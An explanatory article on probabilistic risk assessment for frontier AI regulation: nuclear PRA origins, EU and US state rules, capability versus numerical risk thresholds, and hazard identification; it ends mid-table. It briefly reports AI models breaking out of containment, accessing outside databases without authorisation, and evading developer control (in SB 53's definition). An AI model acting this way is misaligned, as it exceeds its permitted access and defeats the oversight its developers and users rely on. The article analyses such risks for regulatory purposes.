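# Probabilistic risk assessment for AI regulation: what an analyst must represent, estimate and formalise

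## What a probabilistic risk assessment is, and what AI rules ask for

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how likely a complex system is to cause harm and how large that harm would be. An analyst lists the sequences of events that could cause harm, estimates the probability of each, and adds the probabilities of sequences that lead to the same result. Engineers developed the method for nuclear power plants in the 1970s, and the aerospace and chemical industries refined it. Since 2025, the European Union and three US states have passed or begun to apply laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to assess the risk of very large harms. These laws mostly let developers choose the method, so an analyst needs to know what a PRA contains and how much of it the laws require.

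### The three questions

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gives the definition that risk analysts still cite. Under this definition, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? The answers form a list of triplets, each made up of a scenario s, its probability p and a measure of damage x. The risk is the whole set of triplets, R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}. A hazard, by contrast, is only a source of possible harm. The ocean is a hazard to everyone, but crossing it in a rowboat carries a much greater risk than crossing it on a liner.

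In a household with a gas stove, for example, the stove is the hazard. A scenario is a specified sequence of events that leads from the hazard to a harm: someone leaves a pan of oil on the flame, the oil ignites, the smoke alarm fails and the house burns down. Likelihood is the probability of that sequence in a stated period, such as a year. Severity is the size of the harm in a stated unit, such as dollars. Suppose that in a given year there is a 0.10 probability that the worst event is a scorched pan and a 0.01 probability that oil ignites. Suppose also that the alarm fails in one fire out of twenty, and that a working alarm always brings someone in time to save the house. These invented figures give the following list.

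| Worst event of the year | Probability | Loss | Probability of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorched pan, smoke damage | 0.10 | $500 | 0.11 |
| Oil fire, alarm sounds | 0.0095 | $5,000 | 0.01 |
| Oil fire, alarm silent | 0.0005 | $200,000 | 0.0005 |

Plotting the right-hand column against the size of the loss gives what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve. They rejected the common formula "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. Multiplying each probability by its loss and adding the products gives an average of about $198 a year, which would also describe a household that loses $198 every year and never has a fire. Half of the average comes from the bottom row, an event with a chance of one in 2,000, and that is the only row relevant to a law about catastrophes.

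Suppose nobody has tested the alarm for years, and the one-in-twenty chance of failure expresses the household's suspicion that the battery is dead. If someone presses the test button and the alarm sounds, the probability of losing the house falls to almost nothing. If the alarm stays silent, that probability rises to 0.01, twenty times the earlier figure. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more evidence could reduce. But even a household that knew the exact rate at which oil ignites in kitchens like its own could not tell whether its pan would catch fire this year. Analysts call that remaining chance variation aleatory uncertainty.

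Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials, real or imagined, and "probability" for a degree of belief. They define the probability scale using a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Being 63.2% sure that a horse will win means being as sure of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or less while blindfolded. An analyst can therefore assign a probability to an event that has never happened. In reply to the usual complaint about missing data, Kaplan and Garrick argue that without enough data, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability."

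Probability in this sense depends on what the assessor knows. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who did not know that someone had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox, and who would have said it was perfectly safe to reach inside. Two competent assessors with different test results can publish different numbers for the same AI model without either making a mistake. An official who receives such a number therefore also needs the evidence behind it.

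### How regulators came to use the method

The founding example is the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400). *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees, two kinds of diagram that break an accident into smaller failures. There had been too few reactor catastrophes to estimate their probability by counting them, but pumps and valves fail often enough to give usable rates, and the diagrams show how those rates combine into the probability of a catastrophe. Garrick later described the study and the plant assessments that followed it as a new direction in safety analysis.

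The steps have stayed much the same. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a 2016 public explainer from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes them. Analysts first name the outcome they want to prevent, such as damage to the reactor core. They list the initiating events that could cause it, such as a break in a cooling pipe, and estimate how often each occurs. Then they assume each event has happened and work out which combinations of further failures would lead to core damage. Finally, they add up the frequencies of those combinations.

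Nuclear assessments have three levels, each less precise than the last. Level 1 stops at damage to the core, and its uncertainties are fairly small because engineers understand a plant's protective systems very well. Level 2 covers the release of radioactive material from the reactor. Level 3 estimates illness and economic loss, and is the least precise partly because these harms depend on the wind. AI laws cover deaths and financial losses, which correspond to Level 3.

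The Commission's staff use PRA models of individual plants to judge how serious an operator's lapse was and how much extra inspection should follow. They also use PRA to check whether a new rule is strict enough. Plant operators use it to find weak points in a design and to schedule maintenance when several systems are out of service at once. The Commission calls this use of PRA alongside traditional engineering rules "risk-informed" regulation. It expects a PRA to give a distribution of possible frequencies for each outcome, rather than a single figure. Regulators deal with the spread by requiring a wide safety margin or by funding a better model that justifies a narrower one.

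### What the European rules require

Paté-Cornell (2025) distinguishes quantitative risk assessments, which compute the probability and consequences of failure scenarios, from qualitative ones, which usually describe a risk as "small" or as bigger than some other risk. AI rules use the vocabulary of quantitative assessment but mostly accept qualitative assessments.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the language of PRA. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks that arise from the models' capabilities. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025, describes how to do this. The Code is voluntary, and providers that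 sign it can show compliance with the Act by following it, while others must show compliance some other way. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, the signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

The safety chapter divides the work into numbered measures, and they differ a good deal in how much probability they call for.

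| Measure | What a signatory must do | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 Identification | Compile and analyse a list of possible systemic risks, and add those the Code itself specifies | Not required |
| 2.2 Scenarios | Develop "appropriate" scenarios for each risk, in a number and detail of its own choosing | Not required |
| 3.3 Modelling | Model each risk from the scenarios, with methods that are at least "state of the art" | Not expressly required |
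| 3.4 Estimation | Estimate the probability and severity of harm | Required, but words will do |
| 4.1 Acceptance | Set measurable tiers of model capability and decide, with a safety margin, whether the risk is acceptable | Optional in defining the tiers |
| 1.1 Timelines | Estimate when a future model will pass the highest tier reached so far | Not required; the forecast concerns capability |
| 7.2 and 7.3 Reporting | Send regulators the estimates and assumptions, with reasons for accepting the risk | Whatever Measure 3.4 produced |

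Measure 3.4, the important one, requires signatories to estimate probability but lets them do so in words. The Code's examples of acceptable estimates include the single word "moderate", the pair "unlikely" and "high", and a range of percentages paired with a range of euros. If one company uses "unlikely" to mean one chance in ten and another uses it to mean one in ten thousand, both have complied, and an official comparing their reports would see no difference.

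The estimate also need not determine whether a signatory goes ahead. Under Measure 4.1, that decision depends mainly on tiers, which the signatory must define by what the model can do. Such a tier is a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers safeguards, with no probability of harm attached. The signatory may add risk estimates to the definition but does not have to. It must, however, justify the claim that its tiers keep the risk acceptable. Because the Act defines risk by probability and severity, this is hard to do without addressing both. A PRA would be more useful here than anywhere else in the Code.

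Both risk modelling and risk estimation must be "state of the art". Signatories may use a less advanced method only if it can conclusively rule out the risk. The measures on modelling and estimation do not name a method that qualifies as state of the art, and Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 specialists, report that the field has no consensus on one. An official who thinks a signatory's risk model is poor must therefore first establish what a good one looks like. The advantage of the open wording over a fixed list of techniques is that the duty becomes stricter as methods improve, without amendments to the text.

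The provision on timelines is the most openly probabilistic. A signatory may answer it with a probability distribution, for instance a 20% chance of reaching the next tier by June and 60% by December, and may draw on surveys and on joint forecasts with other companies. The signatory must also state its assumptions and uncertainties. The timeline covers only when an ability will arrive, and does not include the chance that somebody then uses it to do harm.

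Regulators have begun to question companies about these documents. The Commission's powers to request information, gain access to models and recall them took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). By November its AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models broke out of containment. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, a notice of 25 November 2026, says the companies had to account for every such breach, say whether it affected the EU, and explain how they had changed their risk assessments in response. The last requirement implies that an incident is evidence that should change an earlier estimate. A company that had published only the word "moderate" could meet it without reporting any change that an outsider can measure.

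The AI Office chairs a taskforce of the Code's signatories. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that, at the taskforce's meeting of 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information on how people use models in practice could support both monitoring after release and the assessment of systemic risk. Under the Code, signatories must also try to gather monitoring data relevant to their timeline forecasts, so the same records could eventually be used to check whether those forecasts were accurate.

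### What the American rules require

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets a severity threshold for catastrophic risk. It defines such a risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

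The statute covers the bottom row of the household's table. It gives exact figures for the loss but describes the probability only as "material". A developer must decide for itself whether a chance of one in 200 a year is material, and a court may decide later. The severity limits also give odd results. Fifty-one serious injuries count the same as 51 deaths, and a thousand separate thefts of $2 million each fall outside the definition, although the total loss is twice the limit.

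Under the statute, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and applies mitigations. When it releases a new frontier model (one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train), it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of such models. The statute doesn't require a probability in any of these documents. It does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, so a cautious lawyer might conclude that describing a risk in words is safer than publishing a percentage.

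*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents this as a deliberate bargain in which companies design the risk management and disclose the evidence, because they hold most of the expertise, and government checks their claims. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must also publish a yearly report of anonymised information on critical safety incidents. This could help analysts, because estimates of AI risk have badly lacked public counts of incidents.

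New York and Illinois have followed California. All three states' laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's bill, the RAISE Act, at one stage had a narrower test of liability than California's. Harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* noted in October 2025. The phrase set no numerical threshold, so a court would have had to interpret "probable".

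Illinois went further on checking compliance when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. It became the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin on 1 January 2028 at the earliest, and penalties match New York's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). As in California, developers must produce a framework that covers the assessment of catastrophic risk, and summaries of the assessments (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The auditor checks whether a company has kept to its own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). A developer whose framework promises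 to rate risk as low, medium or high should therefore pass if it fills in the ratings conscientiously, even if the scale measures the risk badly.

The only federal arrangement is a voluntary accord that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed with the White House in September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies have since accepted. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The commitments do not include a risk estimate or a deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could still add a PRA to its January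 standards without anyone's permission, because it sets those standards itself.

### Why AI fits the classical method badly

A developer that went beyond the law and carried out a full PRA would soon have trouble listing the scenarios. Classical PRA assumes that analysts can say in advance, at least broadly, how a system can fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that this assumption holds for a reactor, because its components and operating limits are known, but not for a general-purpose model that people use in open-ended settings. Such a model can also fail without visible signs, by producing a wrong answer that looks right, and nobody can work out its reasoning from a diagram of its parts.

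Garrick, writing about nuclear plants, ranks one criticism of quantitative risk analysis above all others, which is that the list of scenarios may be incomplete. In 1981 he and Kaplan proposed adding a scenario called "other" to cover everything missing from the list, and giving it a probability, which later analysts call a leak term. The analyst always has some evidence for estimating that probability, namely that no such event has yet occurred. They added that incompleteness is not an argument against building reactors in particular, since an analysis of any alternative would also be incomplete. Both replies are somewhat weaker for AI. A few months without an unlisted accident is much weaker evidence than decades of reactor operation. Withholding a model also has consequences nobody has listed, but the analyses of withholding and releasing it may not be equally incomplete.

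Another difficulty is how quickly AI changes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's analysts can reuse and refine a model of a plant because the plant changes little from year to year, but an AI developer may release a more capable AI model before anyone has finished assessing the last one. Ziosi observes that some hypothetical dangers became documented ones in the year after SB 53 became law, as models found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without authorisation. An assessment from September 2025 that gave such events a very low probability may have been reasonable on the evidence then available, but it would have misled anyone who relied on it a year later. The Code partly addresses this problem by requiring signatories to reassess a model when its risks change materially and to set a safety margin that allows for capabilities improving after the assessment.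 It doesn't specify how wide that margin should be.

Probably the hardest difficulty is that the harm depends on people outside the developer's control. In an invented example, attackers using a certain model make 1,000 attempts a year on hospital networks, 40% of the networks have an unrepaired flaw, and 5% of attempts on those networks succeed. That gives 20 break-ins a year. If the hospitals use the same model to find and repair their flaws, and the vulnerable share falls to 10%, the number drops to 5. If the hospitals do nothing and word spreads among criminals until there are 3,000 attempts, it rises to 60. The model is identical in all three cases, and so is its score on any test of hacking ability. A Level 3 nuclear assessment also has to account for something variable, the wind, but the wind does not adapt to a plant's defences as attackers can adapt to a hospital's.

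## Stating the question and setting the risk levels

In the hospital example, the same model led to between 5 and 60 break-ins a year, depending on what attackers and hospitals did. An analyst who reports one of those figures has to specify which version of the system it covers, whose losses it includes, over what period, and compared with what. Somebody must then decide how many break-ins are too many. That is a value judgement, and hardly anyone has made it openly for AI.

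### Five choices that come before any estimate

| Choice | Some options | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| System assessed | Model alone; model with its tools, safeguards and a stated kind of access | Tools and open access raise the risk, safeguards lower it |
| People harmed | Users; residents of one country; anyone in the world | A wider group raises it |
| Unit of harm | Deaths; injuries; dollars | Decides which scenarios count at all |
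| Period | One use; one year; the life of the model | A longer period raises it |
| Comparison | Total risk; uplift over a baseline | Uplift depends on the baseline |

In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues prefer to define the system as the whole product, including its tools and interface, because a capability does no harm until someone uses it against a target. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate how much access matters in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. By their estimate, a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion a year to cybercrime damage if anyone could use it through a public interface. To bring the added damage from the same model below $1 billion, a developer that admitted only vetted customers would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. The dollar figures are rough because many of the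 inputs are the researchers' own illustrative assumptions.

Even a question about "the model alone" must specify a computing budget, because a model that fails with a small budget may succeed with a larger one. Anterola and colleagues cite tests on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

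Other industries use location to define whose harm counts. US nuclear regulators, for example, count individuals within one mile of a plant for one limit and the population within 50 miles for another. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) says that AI may need no territorial boundary, since a cyberattack can hit a connected computer anywhere. It does suggest limiting which kinds of causation count. Asking whether the harm would have happened without the model isn't enough, because a widely used model contributes a little to a vast number of events. A limit could cover only direct effects, which would include harm by criminals who use the model but not harm to workers it displaces.

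The unit of harm usually depends on the type of risk. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, measure cyber risk in dollars, while Anterola and colleagues measure biological risk in casualties to avoid putting a contested price on a life. An analyst who uses dollars must also define which losses count. One estimate puts global cybercrime damage at about $500 billion a year, including spending on defence, whereas victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. An AI model that raised damage by 1% would add $5 billion to the first figure but $166 million to the second, so it would exceed a $1 billion threshold only if the analyst used the first.

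Whether losses exceed a limit can also depend on whether they are counted per year or per incident. The annual total of $67.9 billion is nearly 68 times California's $1 billion limit, but that limit applies to a single incident. About 73% of the total comes from phishing, email fraud and ordinary malware, which cause many small losses. Anterola and colleagues therefore warn against reading the total as evidence that any single attack would reach the limit.

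Time periods cause problems mainly when people compare limits across industries. The US aviation limit for failures that prevent safe flight and landing is one in a billion per flight hour. Murray and colleagues convert this to one event in 114,155 aircraft-years, which assumes that each aircraft flies continuously. A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year at exactly that rate would have one such failure every 20 years on average. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest a period of 12 months, which suits the business cycle, but they note that a biological weapon may take several years to develop and would then fall outside the assessment.

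### Total risk or uplift

Where AI worsens an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit the risk that AI adds (the uplift), which they call marginal risk. Criminals broke into hospital networks before language models existed, so a developer can reasonably object to being blamed for all such break-ins. Koessler and colleagues would state marginal risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is many more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. For a danger that wouldn't exist without AI, such as a system that escapes human control, uplift and total risk are the same.

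Whether a model complies with a limit on added risk then depends on the baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that developers compare a model with different baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is 1% a year without AI, and a rule lets each new model raise it by at most 0.2 percentage points above its level with the models already on sale. If ten models in a row each add 0.2 points, all ten comply and the risk triples to 3%. If the rule measured the increase from the 1% level instead, only the first would comply. Ziosi and colleagues use the phrase "boiling frog" for this kind of unnoticed rise.

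Including competitors' expected models in the baseline is worse still, because each company could then justify a reckless release by predicting that its rivals will be reckless. A fixed baseline avoids this, but measuring it gets harder every year. Jackson and colleagues expect good data on attacks without AI to become scarce as criminals adopt AI, and think analysts may have to run experiments with recruited participants instead.

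Uplift can also be measured gross or net of the help AI gives defenders. The $67.9 billion is gross. It would fall to $43.1 billion if defensive AI prevented half of the added damage from phishing, email fraud and ordinary malware, and to about $18 billion if defensive AI prevented all of that damage.

An analyst could settle all five choices by asking, "During 2027, by how many percentage points will public access to this model, with its tools and safeguards in place, raise the probability of a single cyberattack that kills more than 50 people anywhere in the world, compared with a world without generative AI?" Two teams that answered this question would at least be estimating the same quantity.

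### Legal categories

The simplest way to set a risk level is to write a category into law. The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and places general-purpose models in its systemic-risk class if their training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An official can apply such rules without estimating risk. Bans also suit harms that nobody can sensibly give a monetary value, such as violations of basic rights.

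However, the categories are only loosely related to risk. Koessler and colleagues regard training compute as a very imperfect proxy, useful as a filter for which models to examine more closely. A model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations is almost the same as one trained with just enough to pass the threshold. Ziosi and colleagues add that companies may game the definitions, and that a general-purpose model does not fit any single category of use.

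### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

Developers' own safety frameworks mostly set levels by what a model can do. This is practical because a developer can test a capability far more reliably than it can estimate a probability of harm, and a test result can trigger a quick response. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" cyber level in its framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model's release on 3 September, confirmed that Astra met the threshold and described stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. Meeting the threshold did not show how likely a serious attack was, with or without those protections.

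*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a review for the University of California, Berkeley, identifies five weaknesses in the cyber thresholds in companies' frameworks. Thresholds concentrate on novel feats, such as taking over a fully patched network, and may miss small improvements in the common attacks that cause most of the damage. They are yes-or-no cut-offs, so a model just below the line is treated as safe. Many lack a clear baseline, and many do not specify whether the assumed attacker is a novice or an expert. Thresholds also rely on words such as "meaningful" and "significant", so a company can decide afterwards what it meant.

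Anthropic's upper threshold for biological and chemical weapons is an example of the last problem. It depends on whether a model could "significantly help" capable groups cause catastrophes far worse than COVID-19. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic, in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.7, conceded that "many models already" give such help if the threshold's wording is taken at face value. The company concluded that this reading did not match the danger it had in mind, and that it would probably revise the wording.

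Some frameworks contain numbers. The Berkeley review mentions a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks (the developer Magic), flaws that would take human experts a month to find (Meta), and events that cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage (xAI). These numbers quantify capability or severity, but not likelihood. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance as a quantified severity and probability.

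Thresholds also differ between companies and change over time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy tied capability levels to safeguards meant to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. The February 2026 version dropped the cyber category. Two months later, Mythos Preview completed the 32-step network attack in 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High", which required safeguards. Mythos Preview, the stronger model, triggered no cyber requirement under Anthropic's policy, though Anthropic could still adopt safeguards voluntarily.

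Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum of enhanced safeguards for any model that can complete the attack at all on a budget of 100 million tokens. To prevent one lucky run from triggering the safeguards, they would require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to exceed zero. But with the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval they specify, a single success always meets this requirement. One success in ten runs, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.3%. Their rule is much clearer than "significantly help", but it needs a higher threshold or a minimum number of successes to work as they intend.

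### Bands in a risk matrix

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, and each cell has a risk level such as "low" or "high". In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil engineer explains that a refinery has hundreds or thousands of risks, which staff can sort quickly if they round each probability to the nearest power of ten and place injuries in a few classes. A well-run US oil company may shut down a plant over a risk in the worst zone, and it closely monitors risks in the next zone until they are fixed. The method needs only rough estimates, which are often all that an AI developer has.

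But rounding can reverse the order of two risks. Suppose a matrix has cut-offs at 10% and 100 deaths. An 11% chance of 101 deaths is high on both scales and lands in the top cell. A 9% chance of 10,000 deaths is high only in severity, so it ranks lower. The expected number of deaths is about 11 for the first risk and 900 for the second, so an official who started with the top cell would address the smaller risk first. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticised matrices for errors of this kind in 2008. Ziosi and colleagues cite him in warning that risk scores can give a false sense of precision, especially when managers use them to compare different fields or to allocate money.

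Finer bands reduce the problem but don't remove it. If each band covers a factor of ten, two risks in the same cell can still differ almost a hundredfold in expected harm, and the same applies to wide bands like those in the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment's framework. The ratings in a matrix also depend on how the analyst divides up the scenarios. A 12% chance of an attack on hospitals is above the 10% cut-off. If the analyst splits this into a 6% chance for public hospitals and a 6% chance for private ones, both fall into the lower band, although the overall risk hasn't changed.

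### Numerical risk thresholds

A numerical risk threshold directly sets how much risk is too much. British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between two such thresholds, many industries require operators to reduce the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This rule is called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable").

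A single pair of numbers cannot cover both small accidents and disasters, so regulators often draw a curve. An F/N diagram uses Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve as a limit on the frequency, F, of events that kill at least N people. The slope reflects the regulator's attitude to disasters, as two invented curves with the same starting point show.

| Deaths, at least | Permitted yearly frequency, falling in proportion to deaths | Permitted yearly frequency, falling with the square of deaths |
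|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |

In the middle column, one event with 1,000 deaths counts about as much as 100 events with 10 deaths each, while in the right-hand column it counts far more. Either curve corrects the matrix's mistake. If the percentages are yearly, an 11% chance of 101 deaths is about 1,100 times the limit on the gentler curve, and a 9% chance of 10,000 deaths is 90,000 times the limit.

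Koessler and colleagues argue that thresholds like these are better founded than capability thresholds because they concern the harm itself. A common unit lets a company divide its safety effort consistently between cyber and biological risks. Fixing the limit in advance makes it harder to decide that an estimate is acceptable after seeing it. Because the developer can choose its own safeguards, the rule doesn't go out of date when better safeguards appear.

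They object to relying on risk thresholds mainly because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. A hard limit also gives a company an incentive to produce a low estimate, which is easy to defend when there is so much uncertainty. One remedy they suggest is having different assessors estimate different stages of an attack, so that nobody can easily steer the total. For now, they recommend choosing a risk threshold, using it to help set capability thresholds, and basing most day-to-day decisions on the capability thresholds. Even then, the risk threshold should be only one input to a decision.

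The derivation might go as follows, with invented numbers. A regulator lets a model raise the annual probability of a biological attack with more than 1,000 deaths by at most one in 10,000. Analysts expect five serious attempts a year by groups that would use the model, so it may raise each attempt's chance of success by at most one in 50,000. The analysts look for the test score at which an increase of that size becomes plausible, and put the capability threshold below it. If the intelligence services then report 50 such attempts a year, the permitted increase falls to one in 500,000, and the threshold has to come down although the model hasn't changed. As Koessler and colleagues point out, companies know most about capabilities and governments know most about attackers, so neither can do this calculation well alone.

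### Dividing a limit

A risk limit for society as a whole has to be divided among developers before a regulator can apply it to any one of them. Suppose a government accepts a probability of one in 10,000 a year that AI causes a catastrophe of a stated size. If ten scenarios could lead to it and five developers contribute to each, dividing the limit equally allows each developer 1/10,000 ÷ 10 ÷ 5, or two in a million a year, for each scenario. If every developer stays within these shares, the total stays within the limit even if the scenarios are linked, because the probability that at least one event happens can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities.

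Equal shares are hard to justify, although they are easy to calculate. A sixth developer would reduce everyone's share to about 1.7 in a million, and it isn't obvious that the existing five should have to adopt stricter safeguards because another company has arrived. A company with most of the world's users might claim a larger share, while a small one might reply that this rewards size. The number of scenarios depends partly on how they are drafted, so a developer could gain an extra allowance by splitting one scenario in two. If the government reserved half of the total for causes that nobody has listed, each share would fall to one in a million with five developers.

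US regulators of rocket launches have tried both separate and combined limits. They once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (explosive debris, toxic release and blast), and later replaced these with a limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total allowed risk barely changed, but a launch with a risk of 60 in a million from debris and almost none from the other two would fail the old rule and pass the new one. A combined limit lets operators reduce whichever risk is cheapest to reduce, but it also lets one danger grow. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for continuous monitoring of a single AI system, divides a risk budget among the system's data, hardware and models and has the same problem, since unused budget in one part can hide an excess in another.

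### Who decides what is acceptable

*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, and finds that government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk and companies must show that they meet it. AI developers mostly set their own levels. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to set them, since the people who bear the risk have no vote in a company's decision to release a model. The case for regulators is even stronger when setting each developer's share of the total acceptable risk, because a developer can't know how much of the total its competitors are using and has an obvious interest in the size of its own share.

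Better estimates would not remove the need for this decision. Two officials can agree that a model adds one in 100,000 a year to the risk of a catastrophe and still disagree about whether to allow it, because they differ over how much its benefits are worth, how much a developer should spend to reduce the risk, or how many safe models they would hold back to stop one dangerous one. They may also differ on whether benefits to some people can justify a risk to others who never consented to it. Consent explains part of the variation in the risk levels people accept. NASA's limit for a crewed mission is a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew, who are volunteers. According to MIRI, the physicist Arthur Compton decided during the Manhattan Project that he would quit if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was higher than three in a million.

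Regulators have usually set acceptable risk levels by copying one another rather than arguing from first principles. Many have settled on a yearly probability of one in a million for the death of an individual. For accidents with 1,000 deaths, the accepted yearly probability ranges from one in a million for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain to one in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland, so precedent gives an AI regulator much less guidance on accidents of that size. The maritime industry attempted a systematic comparison of risks and benefits, using company revenue to measure the benefits. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, since a fundamental scientific advance may barely affect any company's revenue.

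There is also no dependable way yet to turn a chosen limit into working levels for every kind of AI risk. Anterola and colleagues tried to do so for three kinds. For cyberattacks, they obtained figures that depend heavily on their own assumptions. For biological weapons, they concluded that there was too little evidence to support a number. For AI that automates AI research, they proposed a threshold based on the pace of AI progress instead of harm. Ziosi and colleagues find no agreed method for adding up deaths, financial losses, discrimination and loss of public trust, and they leave open whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to block a model. Some industries accept a new risk if the operator achieves an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. Under that rule, a developer could offset a slightly higher chance of a pandemic by reducing hospital break-ins, and a regulator would have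 to decide whether to accept the offset.

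## Finding hazards and the ways they interact

Once an analyst has stated the question and knows the limit, they must find out what could go wrong. A hazard that nobody writes down gets no scenario and no probability, so the rest of the assessment proceeds as if it were impossible. Engineers have several procedures for listing what could go wrong, and each makes some hazards easier to notice than others.

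We can compare them using a hypothetical AI agent that handles housing benefit claims for a county. The agent reads documents claimants upload, checks their income against a state database, and approves, refuses or suspends payments. It also writes the letters to claimants. Three caseworkers review its refusals and can overrule it.

### Starting from a catalogue

The quickest way to begin is to take an existing list of risks and check whether each one could arise in the system being assessed. The best-known list for AI is the AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery of MIT and colleagues first published in 2024, with 777 risks from 43 earlier classifications. They sorted the risks by cause (a person or an AI system, on purpose or not, before or after release) and by subject, such as discrimination or misinformation.

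Discrimination obviously could arise in the county's case, but the analyst still has to work out which claimants would suffer and at which step. A catalogue also contains only what someone has already described. The repository had no category for risks from several AI systems interacting until its maintainers added one in 2025. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) use catalogues as a source of ideas and expect assessors to add hazards specific to their own system. For instance, an entry on phishing in a catalogue of hackers' techniques might prompt someone to ask whether an AI model could write a convincing false message to one particular person.

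### Searching part by part

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the design. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) includes it among the classical techniques that analysts can adapt to advanced AI. A team divides the system into components and lists how each could fail, with the cause and effect of each failure. The team then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the scores to decide what to fix first. Part of the county's table might look like this.

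| Component | Failure | Effect | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
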